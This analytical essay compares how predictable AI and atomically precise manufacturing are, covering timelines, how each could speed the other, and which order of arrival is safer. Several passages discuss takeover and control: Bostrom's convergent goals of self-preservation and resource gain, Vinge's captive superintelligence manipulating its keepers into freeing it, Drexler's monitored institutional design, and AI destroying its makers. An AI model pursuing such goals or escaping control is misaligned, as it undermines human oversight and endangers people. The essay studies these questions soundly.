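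Drexler's ranking should be discounted somewhat, because he wants people to accept his proposals about AI without first having to believe in molecular factories. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes atomically precise manufacturing (APM) as "outside current credibility", even though Drexler thinks the physics is sound. He tells readers they can set it aside for present purposes, which is different from saying it would change little.

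### A design on paper

People who think nanotechnology is easier to foresee usually argue that known physics limits what an APM factory could do, and that Drexler has published a design for one. Engineers can use exploratory engineering to estimate how fast a stiff arm of a given size might swing. Physics also limits how many calculations a computer can do, but that gives no idea of the best plan a superintelligence could think of.

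Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of AI, explains that engineers can make predictions because they choose designs they understand and leave a safety margin. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell what an arbitrary computer program will do, but engineers can still design chips that multiply reliably. Similarly, someone who promises that a bridge will carry 30 tons need not know the exact weight that would break it. *Nanosystems* follows both rules, whereas AI developers today follow neither, since they train a system on enormous amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do.

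In 2022 the Rethink Priorities researcher reasoned similarly that APM was arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than the machine learning of the time was for AGI.

Since then, AI has improved much faster than most forecasters expected, while nobody is close to building an APM factory. Anyone who used this remark to predict which field would advance faster would have been badly wrong.

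But the researcher did not expect APM to come first. The same essay put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 16%, more than three times its figure for advanced nanotechnology. The remark still looks fair about what the finished technology would be like, since a blueprint shows that. Nobody in 2022 could have worked out from the training methods that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis four years later. Researchers could keep improving machine learning without knowing what it would lead to, whereas *Nanosystems* described the end result but left the way to reach it in dispute.

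The researcher also suggested that the stiff machines of a mature APM system might be much more predictable than the early ones engineers would have to build first. If so, physics helps least in predicting the steps that determine when APM arrives. The blueprint helps in judging whether APM is feasible and what its products would be like, but not how soon it would come. Progress in AI has not settled whether AGI is feasible either, though it has made doubts much harder to defend.

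### Trends and money

The timing of AI looks easier to forecast than that of nanotechnology. AI already exists, companies invest heavily in it, and researchers measure it constantly. It is also an information technology, and forecasts about information technologies have a better record.

AI attracts far more money than advanced nanotechnology. The Rethink Priorities researcher guessed in 2022 that $10 million to $100 million a year went to work fairly well directed at advanced nanotechnology. By July 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about $100 billion a year. Revenue is not research spending, but each improvement in AI gives somebody a product to sell, which helps pay for the next improvement. The first steps toward APM would have few commercial uses, so progress depends on a handful of patient funders, and nobody can extrapolate their decisions.

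There is also little trend to extrapolate. The researcher's very rough guess was that people had come 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that rate the rest would take another 315 years, until about 2340, yet the researcher's middle estimate was 2110. The earlier date assumes that work will speed up enormously, and the past rate is no evidence that it will.

Even with a good trend, a forecaster cannot work out a date without knowing what level the trend has to reach. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he also described a 1992 workshop whose participants could not agree how much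 computing power a brain has. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others thought that single neurons might do far more than people supposed, which could leave ordinary machines short by a factor of ten billion.

Those two views differ by a factor of ten million. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing that gap takes about 35 years, which is longer than the range of dates Vinge allowed. His thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Today's forecasters have a milder version of the same problem, because they can project a test score but don't know what score would let an employer do without staff.

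In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wanted to pin down Vinge's dates, among other things. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collected criticisms from thirteen people and Vinge's reply, and an email discussion followed. In one post (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing but would not elaborate on or defend them. He thought Drexler had done much the same with nanotechnology. So in 1998 the dates for the two technologies were about equally poorly supported. Since then people have built up tests, regular surveys and scored predictions for AI, but hardly anything of the kind for atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

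In his replies, Vinge did better with a conditional forecast than with a date. He feared that software would become too complex for engineers to manage if they kept specifying it step by step. He said that a turn to less predictable methods, modelled on biology, would be a strong sign that superhuman intelligence was coming. In that case, he thought, animal or biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which developers train rather than specify step by step, began to dominate AI research in about 2012.

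Trends also give evidence about uptake, since forecasters can count AI's users and watch what they do. Trends give evidence about consequences only for current AI.

### A technology that could do its own engineering

Yudkowsky objects to plotting AI on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy because he thinks sufficiently advanced AI, unlike those technologies, might start doing its own engineering.

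He starts from what intelligence did for humans. Someone comparing the claws and teeth of early humans and lions would have seen no hint that humans would one day drive tanks. Humans won by inventing new ways to fight. Medicine, manufacturing and energy all depend on human intelligence, so a machine that thinks better than people would change the source of progress in all of them. Trends from the period when humans did the engineering would then no longer be a guide to future progress.

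Yudkowsky groups nanotechnology with skyscrapers because neither designs its own improvements. One of his examples is an artificial red blood cell that would let people hold their breath for eight hours. The cell would be remarkable, but it would not design a better one. An atomically precise manufacturing (APM) factory comes closer because it could build another factory, but it would be copying a design that somebody had given it.

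He also thinks people are especially prone to misjudge AI because they predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, even when the others are not human. In one experiment he describes, people who said that God could attend to many events at once retold stories about God as if he dealt with events one at a time. Another group, given the same stories about a computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Forecasters are unlikely to imagine a factory as having human limits in this way.

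Vinge attributed the difficulty to minds greater than ours. He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". One possible reason is that anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would already play as well as that player. If superhuman minds came to drive progress, people would face the same limit in predicting nearly everything that followed. Without such minds, Vinge expected only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In 1998 he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not create the wall, because design problems would become too complex and progress would level off.

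Vinge's critics in 1998 persuaded him to defend a narrower claim, that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still believed the stronger version but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. Hanson had argued that creatures with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms.

Another post by Finney and colleagues uses insects as an example. Butterflies know nothing of human society, but they avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people who try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive among us without understanding what we are doing. People might likewise predict the few things about a superintelligence that mattered most to them. The analogy offers limited reassurance, because insects' instincts come from a very long history of meeting large animals, and people have no such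 history with superintelligence.

Bostrom has since made a stronger case that some foresight is possible, using the idea of convergent intermediate goals, which help a system reach almost any final goal. They include continuing to run, keeping its final goal unchanged, gaining resources and becoming more capable. We can therefore expect a very capable system to pursue these things even if we don't know its final goal or its methods, just as we can expect a chess champion to beat us without knowing how. In one of his examples, a machine turns the solar system into a calculator. We can predict that it would seek more matter to calculate with, whatever the mathematical problem was, without knowing how it would take the planets apart.

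This kind of prediction is coarse and gives no date. It would be useless to a government planning its schools, but it might be enough for someone to decide against building such a machine. It assumes that the system has an open-ended goal and keeps pursuing it.

Drexler accepts that the reasoning is often correct for systems of that kind, but denies that powerful AI has to be like them. "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity," he writes. Animals want to survive because evolution removed those that did not try to, whereas developers select AI models for doing tasks well. Developers also usually leave a trained model unchanged while people use it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents an earlier version of this view, describing advanced AI as a collection of services rather than the usual single mind with aims of its own.

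Drexler proposes using such systems safely by organising them like an ordinary institution. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise them, people would choose, and specialised systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets. A system told to finish a job on time and within budget has a reason to use fewer resources, so Bostrom's prediction would not apply to it. On this view, the consequences of AI depend mainly on what people ask it to do, and they would be hard to forecast for the same reasons as the consequences of electricity.

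Vinge had already criticised Drexler's earlier ideas about controlling superintelligence. A captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers has a year to plan for every 32 seconds they have, and Vinge expected it to give helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than its rivals, so competition would favour machines with fewer restrictions. Drexler's institution answers the first worry better than the second, because it does not depend on one captive mind, and its critics and monitors could be as capable as the systems they check. But to compete, it would still have to be as fast and cheap as an organisation without those checks.

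People may sometimes want AI systems that act on their own, even if plenty of powerful systems that do not are available. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime reader who admires Drexler's work, lists this in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* among the questions Drexler says little about. He does not read Drexler as predicting how developers will build AI, and Drexler himself says his work "is not an exercise in prediction". Drexler has therefore given a good reason to think that autonomous agents are avoidable, which is much weaker than a reason to expect people to avoid them.

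There is already some evidence about what people want, since coding agents spread quickly in 2025 while agents for ordinary consumers struggled. Programmers can test an agent's work and undo its mistakes, whereas a customer whose agent has bought the wrong flight may be stuck with it. The difference fits Drexler's picture of AI doing bounded tasks while people check the results. But the consumer products may just not have been good enough yet, in which case demand will grow as they improve.

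### Who controls the machines

A more sweeping view is that nobody can foresee the social consequences of either technology, because those consequences depend on politics and on who owns the machines. Joy quotes an unusually clear statement of this view by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

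In the passage's scenario, machines can do everything better than people. If people let the machines make all the decisions, nobody can guess the result, because the machines' behavior would be unpredictable. If people keep control, it will belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else, and a more humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted one might look after people but leave them with no more freedom than domestic animals.

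In the last three outcomes the machines are the same and only the owners differ. APM raises the same worry. Vinge credits Drexler with the remark that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Rulers have always needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and either technology could remove much of that need. An engineer who knew everything about the machines would still not know what the rulers would do, just as the properties of the electric motor did not determine whether it would help small workshops or mass production.

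Some political developments are predictable, though. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it happened anyway. It was predictable because each side had an obvious reason to keep up with the other. He also reports an argument that nanotechnology would make such a race worse, because two evenly matched rivals would have strong reasons to keep arming and, in a crisis, to strike first.

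Drexler also reasons from incentives but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He assumes that each doubling of a country's resources is worth about as much to it as the last, so the value of resources grows with their logarithm. If AI makes the world a thousand times richer, a country that keeps a half share gains ln(1000), or about 6.9 units of value. Winning a dangerous race and raising its share from 50% to 90% would add only ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.6, so the country would be foolish to risk the first gain for the second.

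The calculation is correct but leaves out fear. A country may want a larger share because it expects its rival to take advantage if its share is smaller. In that case, the extra 0.6 badly understates what is at stake. Drexler recognises this and says cooperation would also need working defences and ways for each side to check on the other. The two forecasts differ mainly because the argument Bostrom reports starts from security and Drexler starts from wealth. We can use incentives to predict what governments will do if they care mostly about one or the other, but not to predict which they will care about.

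The argument from politics is therefore too strong if it means that no forecast is possible, but it is right that engineering cannot settle the consequences of either technology. A forecaster has to predict the owners of both APM and AI, but with AI must also predict whether the owners will stay in charge. This makes the consequences of AI at least as hard to foresee as those of APM, and probably harder.

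### Which disagreements are real

Several of these apparently conflicting views are compatible. The Rethink Priorities researcher could be right that APM had the better blueprint, and forecasters who rely on AI's trends could be right that AI has the better evidence about timing. Yudkowsky's objection to the graph is compatible with using trends until AI can do most of the engineering. Vinge similarly based his date on hardware trends and placed his wall after it. *AI 2027* also follows trends until AI automates coding, and then departs from them.

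Drexler and the researcher also seem to disagree about how much APM matters, but most of the difference comes from which technology they suppose arrives first. The researcher gave a 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology would have very dramatic effects if it arrived within about twenty years and before transformative AI. Drexler calls APM secondary because he is thinking of a world that already has very powerful AI.

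Drexler's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Vinge is harder to resolve. Part of it is about feasibility, since Vinge doubted that people could control a superintelligence without making it much less useful. The rest is about adoption, because a safe arrangement makes little difference if companies and governments choose a less cautious one. Researchers can't test the first part until such systems exist, but they can already see how much authority people give current AI agents and how often somebody checks the agents' work.

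## How fast progress in one technology could change the other

Drexler and the Rethink Priorities researcher judged nanotechnology's importance differently mainly because they made different assumptions about whether it or AI would arrive first. The order matters because each technology could speed up the other and change how dangerous it is. Nanotechnology here means atomically precise manufacturing (APM) or something with the same capabilities, since other advances, such as better coatings, would do little for AI.

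### If nanotechnology comes first

The researcher guessed that better computers would be among the first important effects of advanced nanotechnology, ahead of new weapons. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, also expects circuits built with atomic precision in three dimensions to greatly outperform today's chips. Neither gives a figure. If computing became a thousand times cheaper within a few years, AI developers would get about ten doublings in computing per dollar, which would take fifteen years at one doubling every eighteen months.

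Advanced AI would probably arrive sooner as a result. Hardware and software can partly replace each other, so a developer with enormous computing power can succeed with a cruder method. Bostrom discussed the dangers of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant pages, he thought developers with more hardware would need less understanding of what they were building and rely more on brute force.

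More groups could also afford to try building advanced AI. Writers on AI use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation where cheap, powerful computers are plentiful before anyone has found the right method. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an overhang would let small teams, or in the worst case anyone with a personal computer, build superintelligence, and that small teams might have no money for safety work and would be harder for regulators to find.

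Cheap computing might also shorten the last stage, in which an AI system improves its own design until it is superintelligent. Umbrello and Baum base their term for AI mainly on this possibility. While the system is improving, people can still train it to behave well. They would have many chances to notice and correct a bad tendency over several years, but hardly any in a week. Bostrom added that people would find it harder to limit how much hardware the AI could get. But he saw one advantage in a fast rise, because it makes a single project more likely to end up in control, without rivals.

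He also considered the good that faster computers had already done. They had made the internet possible, for example, and people worried about AI had found each other through it. He thought existing hardware was probably good enough for such purposes. According to the reading group's summary, Kenzi Amodei replied that people could have said the same about machines in the 1800s and would have been wrong. This is a fair warning to forecasters, but it doesn't show that the next improvement in hardware will be as beneficial as the last.

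Nanotechnology might make AI safer by providing cheap, tiny sensors that could help governments find every group working on advanced AI and check its precautions. Umbrello and Baum mention this benefit but worry about privacy, trade secrets and relations between countries, and Baum has argued elsewhere that such surveillance might do more harm than good. Nanotechnology could also make AI projects harder to find. Today's leading projects need huge data centres, which inspectors can find, but if APM shrank the computers, a project might fit into an ordinary room. It isn't clear that the sensors would improve faster than the projects shrank.

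Umbrello and Baum conclude that APM's effect on AI is probably negative. They think it could be comparable to APM's effects on climate change and nuclear war if the danger of an AI catastrophe is large and the speed of the last stage matters a lot. Both conditions are forecasts about AI, so studying nanotechnology alone is not enough to estimate the effect.

Bostrom also thought nanotechnology could speed up AI development by improving hardware, but he gave this effect less weight. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he listed it as one of three ways nanotechnology could threaten humanity's survival, and he was more worried about the other two, weapons races and grey goo. He thought faster progress toward nanotechnology would probably increase the overall risk.

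The case these arguments describe now seems less likely than it did when people made them, because AI has advanced so quickly on chips with circuits printed on silicon. But a mild version of the effect has already happened. The features on those chips are far smaller than 100 nanometres, so nanotechnology in the broad sense has been speeding up AI for two decades. Roco's totals include much of the chip industry because its chips have features this small.

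### If AI comes first

The protein route Drexler proposed in 1981 was extremely difficult for decades because nobody could reliably predict what shape a given chain of amino acids would fold into. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts these shapes, and later models that generate new proteins have made the work far easier. Drexler says the old obstacle "has melted away".

He also says that many steps remain. Engineers would have to combine proteins into working systems, use those systems to make better materials and devices, and repeat this for several generations. When the Rethink Priorities researcher looked in 2022, nobody had demonstrated what may be the first step, a structure built from proteins that positions and assembles molecules. AI has made proteins much easier to design, but engineers are still a long way from building a molecular factory with them.

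If design is the slow step at every stage, as Drexler expects, anyone who can forecast AI can more or less forecast nanotechnology too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, which leads to a similar conclusion, and it lists nanotechnology among the dangers. If that decade began in 2030, the eighty years of progress left before the researcher's middle estimate of 2110 would take eight years, until 2038. The actual date would be somewhat later, because the estimate already allowed for some help from AI.

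Others expect even faster progress. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology now foreseeable, and gave mature molecular manufacturing as his leading example. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher now at METR, has written that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably have molecular nanotechnology a year or two after it began inventing things. She expects near-light-speed spacecraft at about the same time.

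Denain and Ho (2026) divide Cotra's claim into two parts in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay published in Epoch AI's newsletter in July that gives their own views. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers could then build almost anything within a couple of years. They point out that hardly anyone has checked the second part. People have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build, yet a nuclear weapon is much harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it.

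Denain and Ho propose a way to check this. A researcher would define one technology concretely, state some assumptions about AI (how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, what machinery they can operate), and then estimate the time and resources needed. This method adds a workforce to Drexler's exploratory engineering and, unlike *Nanosystems*, would produce a date, conditional on those assumptions. Denain and Ho know of only one public attempt. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks. Denain and Ho offer no estimate for nanotechnology.

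A crude one is possible using the 315 years that the rest of the work would take at the researcher's guess of the past rate. Let s be the share of that time taken up by steps AI cannot hurry, such as waiting for a reaction or building the next generation of tools. Let k be how many times faster AI makes everything else. The remaining time is then

315 × (s + (1 − s) / k) years.

| Share AI cannot hurry | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 1,000 times faster |
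|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 years | 4 months |
| 1% | 34 years | 3.5 years |
| 5% | 46 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 60 years | 32 years |

To finish within two years, even with the larger speedup, the share of the work that AI cannot accelerate must be no more than about half of one per cent. This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because the 315 years reflect a tiny effort. A huge effort could run many experiments at the same time and choose them better, which would shorten the slow steps too. But the table does show that making AI a hundred times faster hardly shortens the total time if a tenth of the work has to wait for something physical.

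Nobody knows how large that share is. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI had lengthened their backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests it is not tiny. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a superintelligence orders DNA online and gets a laboratory to mix it into tiny machines. A critic raised a stronger objection, arguing that this would fail even with 10,000 attempts in parallel, because the necessary data do not exist until somebody measures the new molecules. Physicists need accelerators for the same reason, since no amount of thought about low-energy measurements would tell them how matter behaves at high energies.

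Drexler is more confident about calculation and says that existing software can easily model the machinery he has in mind. He and the critic may both be right, because simulating how a finished machine would move is a different problem from discovering which mixture of chemicals, under which conditions, will produce it.

Chemists and physicists have raised several doubts about diamond-like machines, and AI could help with some more than others. The scientist who expected the reactions, parts and power supply to take more than three generations of graduate students was largely describing a shortage of labour, which AI might remove. If Moriarty is right that only a limited range of materials will work, extra researchers would only find that limit sooner. Jones doubts that there is a route from soft machines to hard ones. AI could search for one far more thoroughly than people have, but the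 search would fail if no route exists.

The other difficulty is that somebody has to build the equipment. In an online discussion of a recent fast AI scenario, a commenter with long experience of industrial plants said that even folding sheet metal is extremely hard to teach a machine, and that getting self-building factories running would take years. Someone defending the scenario replied that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to having capable robots. On that view, both forecasts depend on the same assumption about AI.

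Denain and Ho expect two other objections to their procedure. The first is that exploratory engineering never works. They answer with Tsiolkovsky's rockets and with Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early, but admit that they picked successes and that the failures might look much worse. The second is that nobody can predict the methods of a superintelligence. They reply that this isn't necessary, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build APM within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if the procedure finds that expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed. In that case, Denain and Ho say, the exercise would at least clarify which abilities people disagree about.

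Laboratory results from 2026 give some support to both sides. The May preprint on placing carbon atoms and the Oak Ridge AI system from September, which manipulates single molecules, both use the microscope route. The researcher did not consider this the most promising route, but counted quick progress on it among the surprises that could bring APM early. The Oak Ridge work is also a direct example of AI doing nanotechnology research. But even if AI made a microscope a million times faster, its working part would still need about 300 million years to move its own weight in material.

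On the soft route, only some of the problems that still limit DNA origami are design problems. If the same is true of protein machines, Drexler's slow step will be making things rather than designing them, and the larger values in the first column of the table will apply.

### Which would be safer first

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that it would be better for superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. If it goes well, a superintelligence could prevent armies and terrorists from misusing nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its dangers without that help and then face those of superintelligence. He concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

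Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave AI and nanotechnology each a 5% chance of causing human extinction. On those estimates, the total risk is 5% if AI comes first, because a successful superintelligence would protect against the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, the risk is 5% plus 5% of the remaining 95%, or 9.75%, so putting AI first nearly halves it. The calculation assumes that the order doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

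It also leaves out time, which Bostrom's later distinction between state risks and step risks takes into account. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer people stay in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People face a step risk once, while moving into a new condition, and waiting does not by itself make it larger. Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk. People can use the time before it to prepare, but state risks build up in the meantime.

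*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 points of risk a year. If these were the only other dangers, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

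But people might also create other dangerous technologies while they waited. The same source adds up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks from human activity, for a total of about 8% this century, compared with his 10% for AI. This is the best argument for hurrying. However, rushing to build superintelligence before the other technologies arrive leaves less time to make it safe.

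Combining the two sets of figures gives a limit on how much it is worth hurrying superintelligence so that it arrives before nanotechnology. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and nanotechnology 5%, the total risk is 50% if AI comes first and 52.5% if nanotechnology does. The better order lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, as much as two and a half years of safety research would. If people had to bring superintelligence forward by more than that to get the better order, they would do better to let nanotechnology come first. The gain is smaller than before because nanotechnology adds less to the total risk when the risk from AI is high, so this reason for hurrying AI is weaker for people who think AI is more dangerous.

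The gain also depends on whether nanotechnology would come first. The researcher estimated at most a 2% chance of that by 2040. Even if nanotechnology that came first had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the risk would be at most 1%, and avoiding it would be worth half a percentage point, or six months of research. Nanotechnology is therefore a weak reason to hurry AI over the next couple of decades, and engineered pandemics are a stronger one.

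Classing nanotechnology as a step risk also seems only partly right. An accident while building the first assemblers would be a danger of the transition, but if many governments or small groups owned factories that could make powerful weapons, the danger would continue until somebody found a way to control the factories. A 1% risk each year would add up to about 18% over twenty years. Getting nanotechnology first would therefore do far less harm if superintelligence followed after two years than after fifty. The same may apply to AI, which is a step risk only if the first superintelligence can prevent anyone from building a dangerous one later. With several companies and countries close behind each other, each new system might bring its own risk.

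The AI researcher Ben Goertzel prefers the same order for somewhat different reasons. In a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, he argues that Bostrom plays down the dangers of other technologies. Goertzel says that, over time, fewer people with less specialised knowledge can do more damage, and he sees no reason to assume that defences will keep ahead. He proposes an "AGI Nanny", an AI somewhat more capable than people that would protect them from their own technologies while even more advanced AI developed gradually. He admits that this would be a kind of police state, though he hopes for a compassionate one, and that his argument is not conclusive.

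Umbrello and Baum quote another of Goertzel's reasons for wanting AI to come early relative to nanotechnology and 3D printing. He thinks a very sudden rise to superintelligence is unlikely, but more likely if those technologies are already advanced. Someone could accept this argument about nanotechnology's effect on AI without accepting Bostrom's, which concerns what AI would do about nanotechnology, and vice versa.

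Goertzel also agrees with Bostrom that AI could take people by surprise more easily than an assembler could, because an assembler would need new hardware that observers would notice, while a few clever programmers might write an AI at home. He was probably right about assemblers. He was less accurate about AI, since the strongest systems of 2026 came from companies that spent huge amounts on data centres, and their competitors could see them doing it.

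Umbrello and Baum reply that Bostrom's argument assumes nanotechnology would be harmful on balance without AI to manage it. They don't accept this assumption, because their own estimate of the net effect was slightly positive. Their reply is only partly convincing. Bostrom's argument needs only some serious danger from nanotechnology that a superintelligence could reduce, since developing nanotechnology second would postpone its benefits, not cancel them. The reply does hold for benefits that can't wait, such as replacing nuclear weapons before a war. If APM prevented such a war, it would lower the state risk in the years before superintelligence, and the first step of Bostrom's argument would be mistaken.

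Amodei has a stranger objection to the claim that state risks are small. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so something must usually stop life from spreading visibly through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, it is probably not a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes, because an AI that took over a galaxy would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. The obstacle would then be something that usually strikes before superintelligence, which would be a reason to hurry. But it may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. A reader of the summary added that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading through space. The argument is ingenious, but it doesn't identify the earlier danger and is a very uncertain basis for policy.

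The preferred timing also depends on people's values. Bostrom distinguishes the interests of people now alive from an impersonal view that counts future people equally. Many people now alive will die of diseases that advanced technology might cure, so they have more reason to accept a risk to get the technology sooner. From the impersonal view, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with losing the whole future.

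One apparent solution is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2022, the researcher recommended a similar approach for advanced nanotechnology and advised against speeding up its development, because its effects could be very good or very bad, faster progress would be hard to reverse, and people could learn more by waiting.

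Coordination between countries would be difficult, and the links between the technologies create a separate problem. If AI does most of the design of molecular machines, speeding up AI also speeds up nanotechnology, so people could not safely assume that bringing superintelligence forward by decades would leave the timing of nanotechnology unchanged. Faster progress in AI also doesn't guarantee that superintelligence comes first. An AI that falls well short of it might be good enough at chemistry to give people APM but unable to protect them from its misuse. The researcher did say that AI short of transformative could bring surprisingly fast progress, so this possibility isn't far-fetched. AI would then have caused the order Bostrom considers worse, in which nanotechnology arrives before superintelligence.

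### How an error about AI carries over

The larger part of the researcher's 4 to 5% for advanced nanotechnology by 2040 was the chance that transformative AI arrives first and then helps to develop it, which came from multiplying three guesses:

16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%.

The 16% is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, and the 50% is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible. The 40% is the chance that somebody develops advanced nanotechnology between the arrival of transformative AI and 2040, if both conditions hold. The researcher invited readers to substitute their own numbers.

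The first number now looks low to many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 would be at least as large as agriculture's, so 40% is a reasonable round figure for a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. Someone persuaded by the fast scenarios might say 80%. Changing only the first number gives 40% × 50% × 40% = 8%, or 80% × 50% × 40% = 16%.

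Even these results are too low, because the third factor would rise as well. People who become more confident of transformative AI by 2040 usually also expect it earlier, which leaves more years to apply it to chemistry before then. Suppose the 40% is based on an average of five years between transformative AI and 2040, with the same chance of success each year. The chance of failure is then 60% over five years and 60% × 60% = 36% over ten, so the chance of success over ten years is 64%.

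| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Third factor kept at 40% | Third factor raised to 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3% | 5% |
| 40% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 16% | 26% |

Someone who switches from the researcher's view of AI to the fastest one should therefore raise their forecast for nanotechnology about eightfold, from 3% to 26%, even without new results in chemistry. The first factor is five times as large, and the extra years account for the rest of the increase.

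The second factor is different because AI cannot make an impossible machine possible. If feasibility is put at 50%, no amount of AI progress could take the forecast above 50%. The researcher's guess about feasibility moved between 20% and 70%. With 80% for AI and 40% for the third factor, that range takes the forecast from about 6% to 22%. AI could show which end of that range is nearer the truth, perhaps quite early, by finding a set of reactions that works or a good reason why none does.

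Almost all of the forecast for nanotechnology by 2040 then depends on AI. In the researcher's figures, the route through transformative AI already supplied about two-thirds of the total. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, there is only a 20% chance that nanotechnology would have to be developed without it, and the 1 to 2% for that route falls below half of one per cent. If AI then stalled, a forecaster who had said 26% would have to lower that to about 1 or 2%.

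AI depends much less on nanotechnology than nanotechnology does on AI. Nanotechnology had so little chance of arriving first that even a large mistake about it would hardly change a forecast of AI by 2040. Once AI has produced APM, though, the better computers it makes possible could speed AI up again. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists improved hardware among the ways in which a superintelligence would lead to a more advanced one. A delay in nanotechnology might therefore slow the later stages of AI, even if it did not delay the first transformative systems.

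Linked forecasts also make a list of predictions look better supported than it is. Drexler's 1995 forecasts for 2026, for instance, failed together. If a forecaster now gives dates for superintelligence, atomically precise manufacturing and cures for ageing, and the last two depend on the first, the three predictions will tend to succeed or fail together. A good score on that list would be stronger evidence of one good judgement than of general forecasting ability.

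The third factor is where people differ most. Somebody who accepts Cotra's claim of a year or two might put it at 95%, and somebody who thinks that most of the work consists of slow experiments might put it at 5%. If both gave transformative AI an 80% chance and feasibility a 50% chance, the first would get 38% and the second 2%, a nearly twentyfold difference about nanotechnology despite their agreement on when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, in October 2025 that people's views about AI depend heavily on how much they expect it to speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing. According to the interview, people disagree by a factor of a thousand about AI's effect on economic growth.
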